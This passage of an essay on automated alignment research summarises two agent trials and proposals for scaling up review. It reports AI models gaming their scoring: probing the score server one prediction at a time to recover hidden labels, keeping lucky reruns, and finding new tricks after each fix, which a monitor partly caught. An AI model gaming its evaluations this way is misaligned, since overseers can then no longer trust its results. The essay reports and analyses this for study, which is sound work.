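Two trials at Anthropic in 2026 avoided most of the fuzziness by choosing alignment problems with an objective score. The earlier one is the experiment in which nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 and two people 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain that the task was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, much as people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

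(trained model's performance − weak model's performance) / (performance after training on the true labels − weak model's performance).

The models had no direct access to the true labels. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

The researchers report spending far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to invent them. This is direct but informal support for Leike's premise in alignment research. However, much of the evaluation had already come from the score.

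The results were also uneven in other settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within noise.

The cheating supports the claim that AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. Some models worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues predicted none of the tricks they observed, and the models found new ones after each fix. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed a test on a different set of problems, a common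 check for such shortcuts.

The second trial is a direct response to Bowkis and colleagues. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The researchers used benchmarks to judge whether a method worked, so a persuasive write-up couldn't improve its score. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on several benchmarks at once, while another benchmark stayed hidden from them.

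The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method also beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, who could revise their methods and take the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the people couldn't revise theirs. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly reruns in the hope of a lucky score, and none of these became a reported method.

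The agents' choices show how correlated AI research can be. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. Both followed the dominant approach in published research.

The trial also gives an example of a flaw that can pass an objective check. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten reported methods passed, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A supervisor who saw only the passes would have missed this pattern. The samples were so small that the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be noise, but ten out of ten probably isn't, even though some of the runs started from the same model. Chen,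 Wen and Kirchner disclose this and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing was lost.

These trials are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when people have already found a sound way to score it. People still had to do the fuzzy work of choosing the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that their agents have no target when a problem is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

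Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test oversight on fuzzy tasks against a known answer. Researchers could use questions that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and measure how much the non-expert's verdicts improve with AI help. Or they could give models the notes and code from a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and compare the models' conclusions with the project's findings. Both tests are limited to questions that someone can already answer.

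### More research than people can review

Even if people can judge a single piece of research well, they may not be able to keep up with the amount that AI produces. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter by discouraging people who weren't serious. AI removes most of that effort, but reviewers still have to examine papers one at a time, and each new reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument.

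Suppose a group of reviewers can properly check 100 papers a year, and a tenth of all papers contain a serious flaw. If the number of papers grows from 100 to 10,000 a year, the reviewers can check only 1% of them, and about 990 flawed papers go unchecked.

Better models could review papers as well as write them, but Ma doubts that this is enough. One better generator can produce any number of plausible papers, while a better reviewer still has to work through each of them. Careless authors can also keep using worse systems. These are good reasons to worry about scientific publishing, where anyone can submit a paper, but they apply less to a laboratory that chooses which models do its research. The laboratory can run extra copies of an AI reviewer as well as of an AI researcher, and reviewing may take less computation than the research, as it did with planted flaws in code. Blind spots shared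 by all the copies may be a bigger problem there than the number of papers. The number of papers is most worrying when a person has to make the final judgement.

A laboratory could also ignore all of the 10,000 papers except the 100 that people have checked, but someone would have to choose those 100. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent chooses them, people have fewer results to combine but must trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

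Ma would instead make each paper easier to check. Authors would publish a "blueprint" alongside it, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer could examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. If a blueprint takes an author 20 hours and saves each reader two, it saves time overall once the paper has more than ten readers. Ma has built a prototype but hasn't yet measured whether it saves time or helps reviewers find errors. An author could also write a plausible blueprint for a bad paper, though that would at least commit the author to specific claims a reviewer could challenge.

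Bowkis and colleagues have a related idea for a whole body of research. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture what the earlier ones had found. People would review only the new studies, which would be much quicker than reviewing all the research. A second agent would read the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if the original studies all made the same mistake, the new ones could score well by repeating it.
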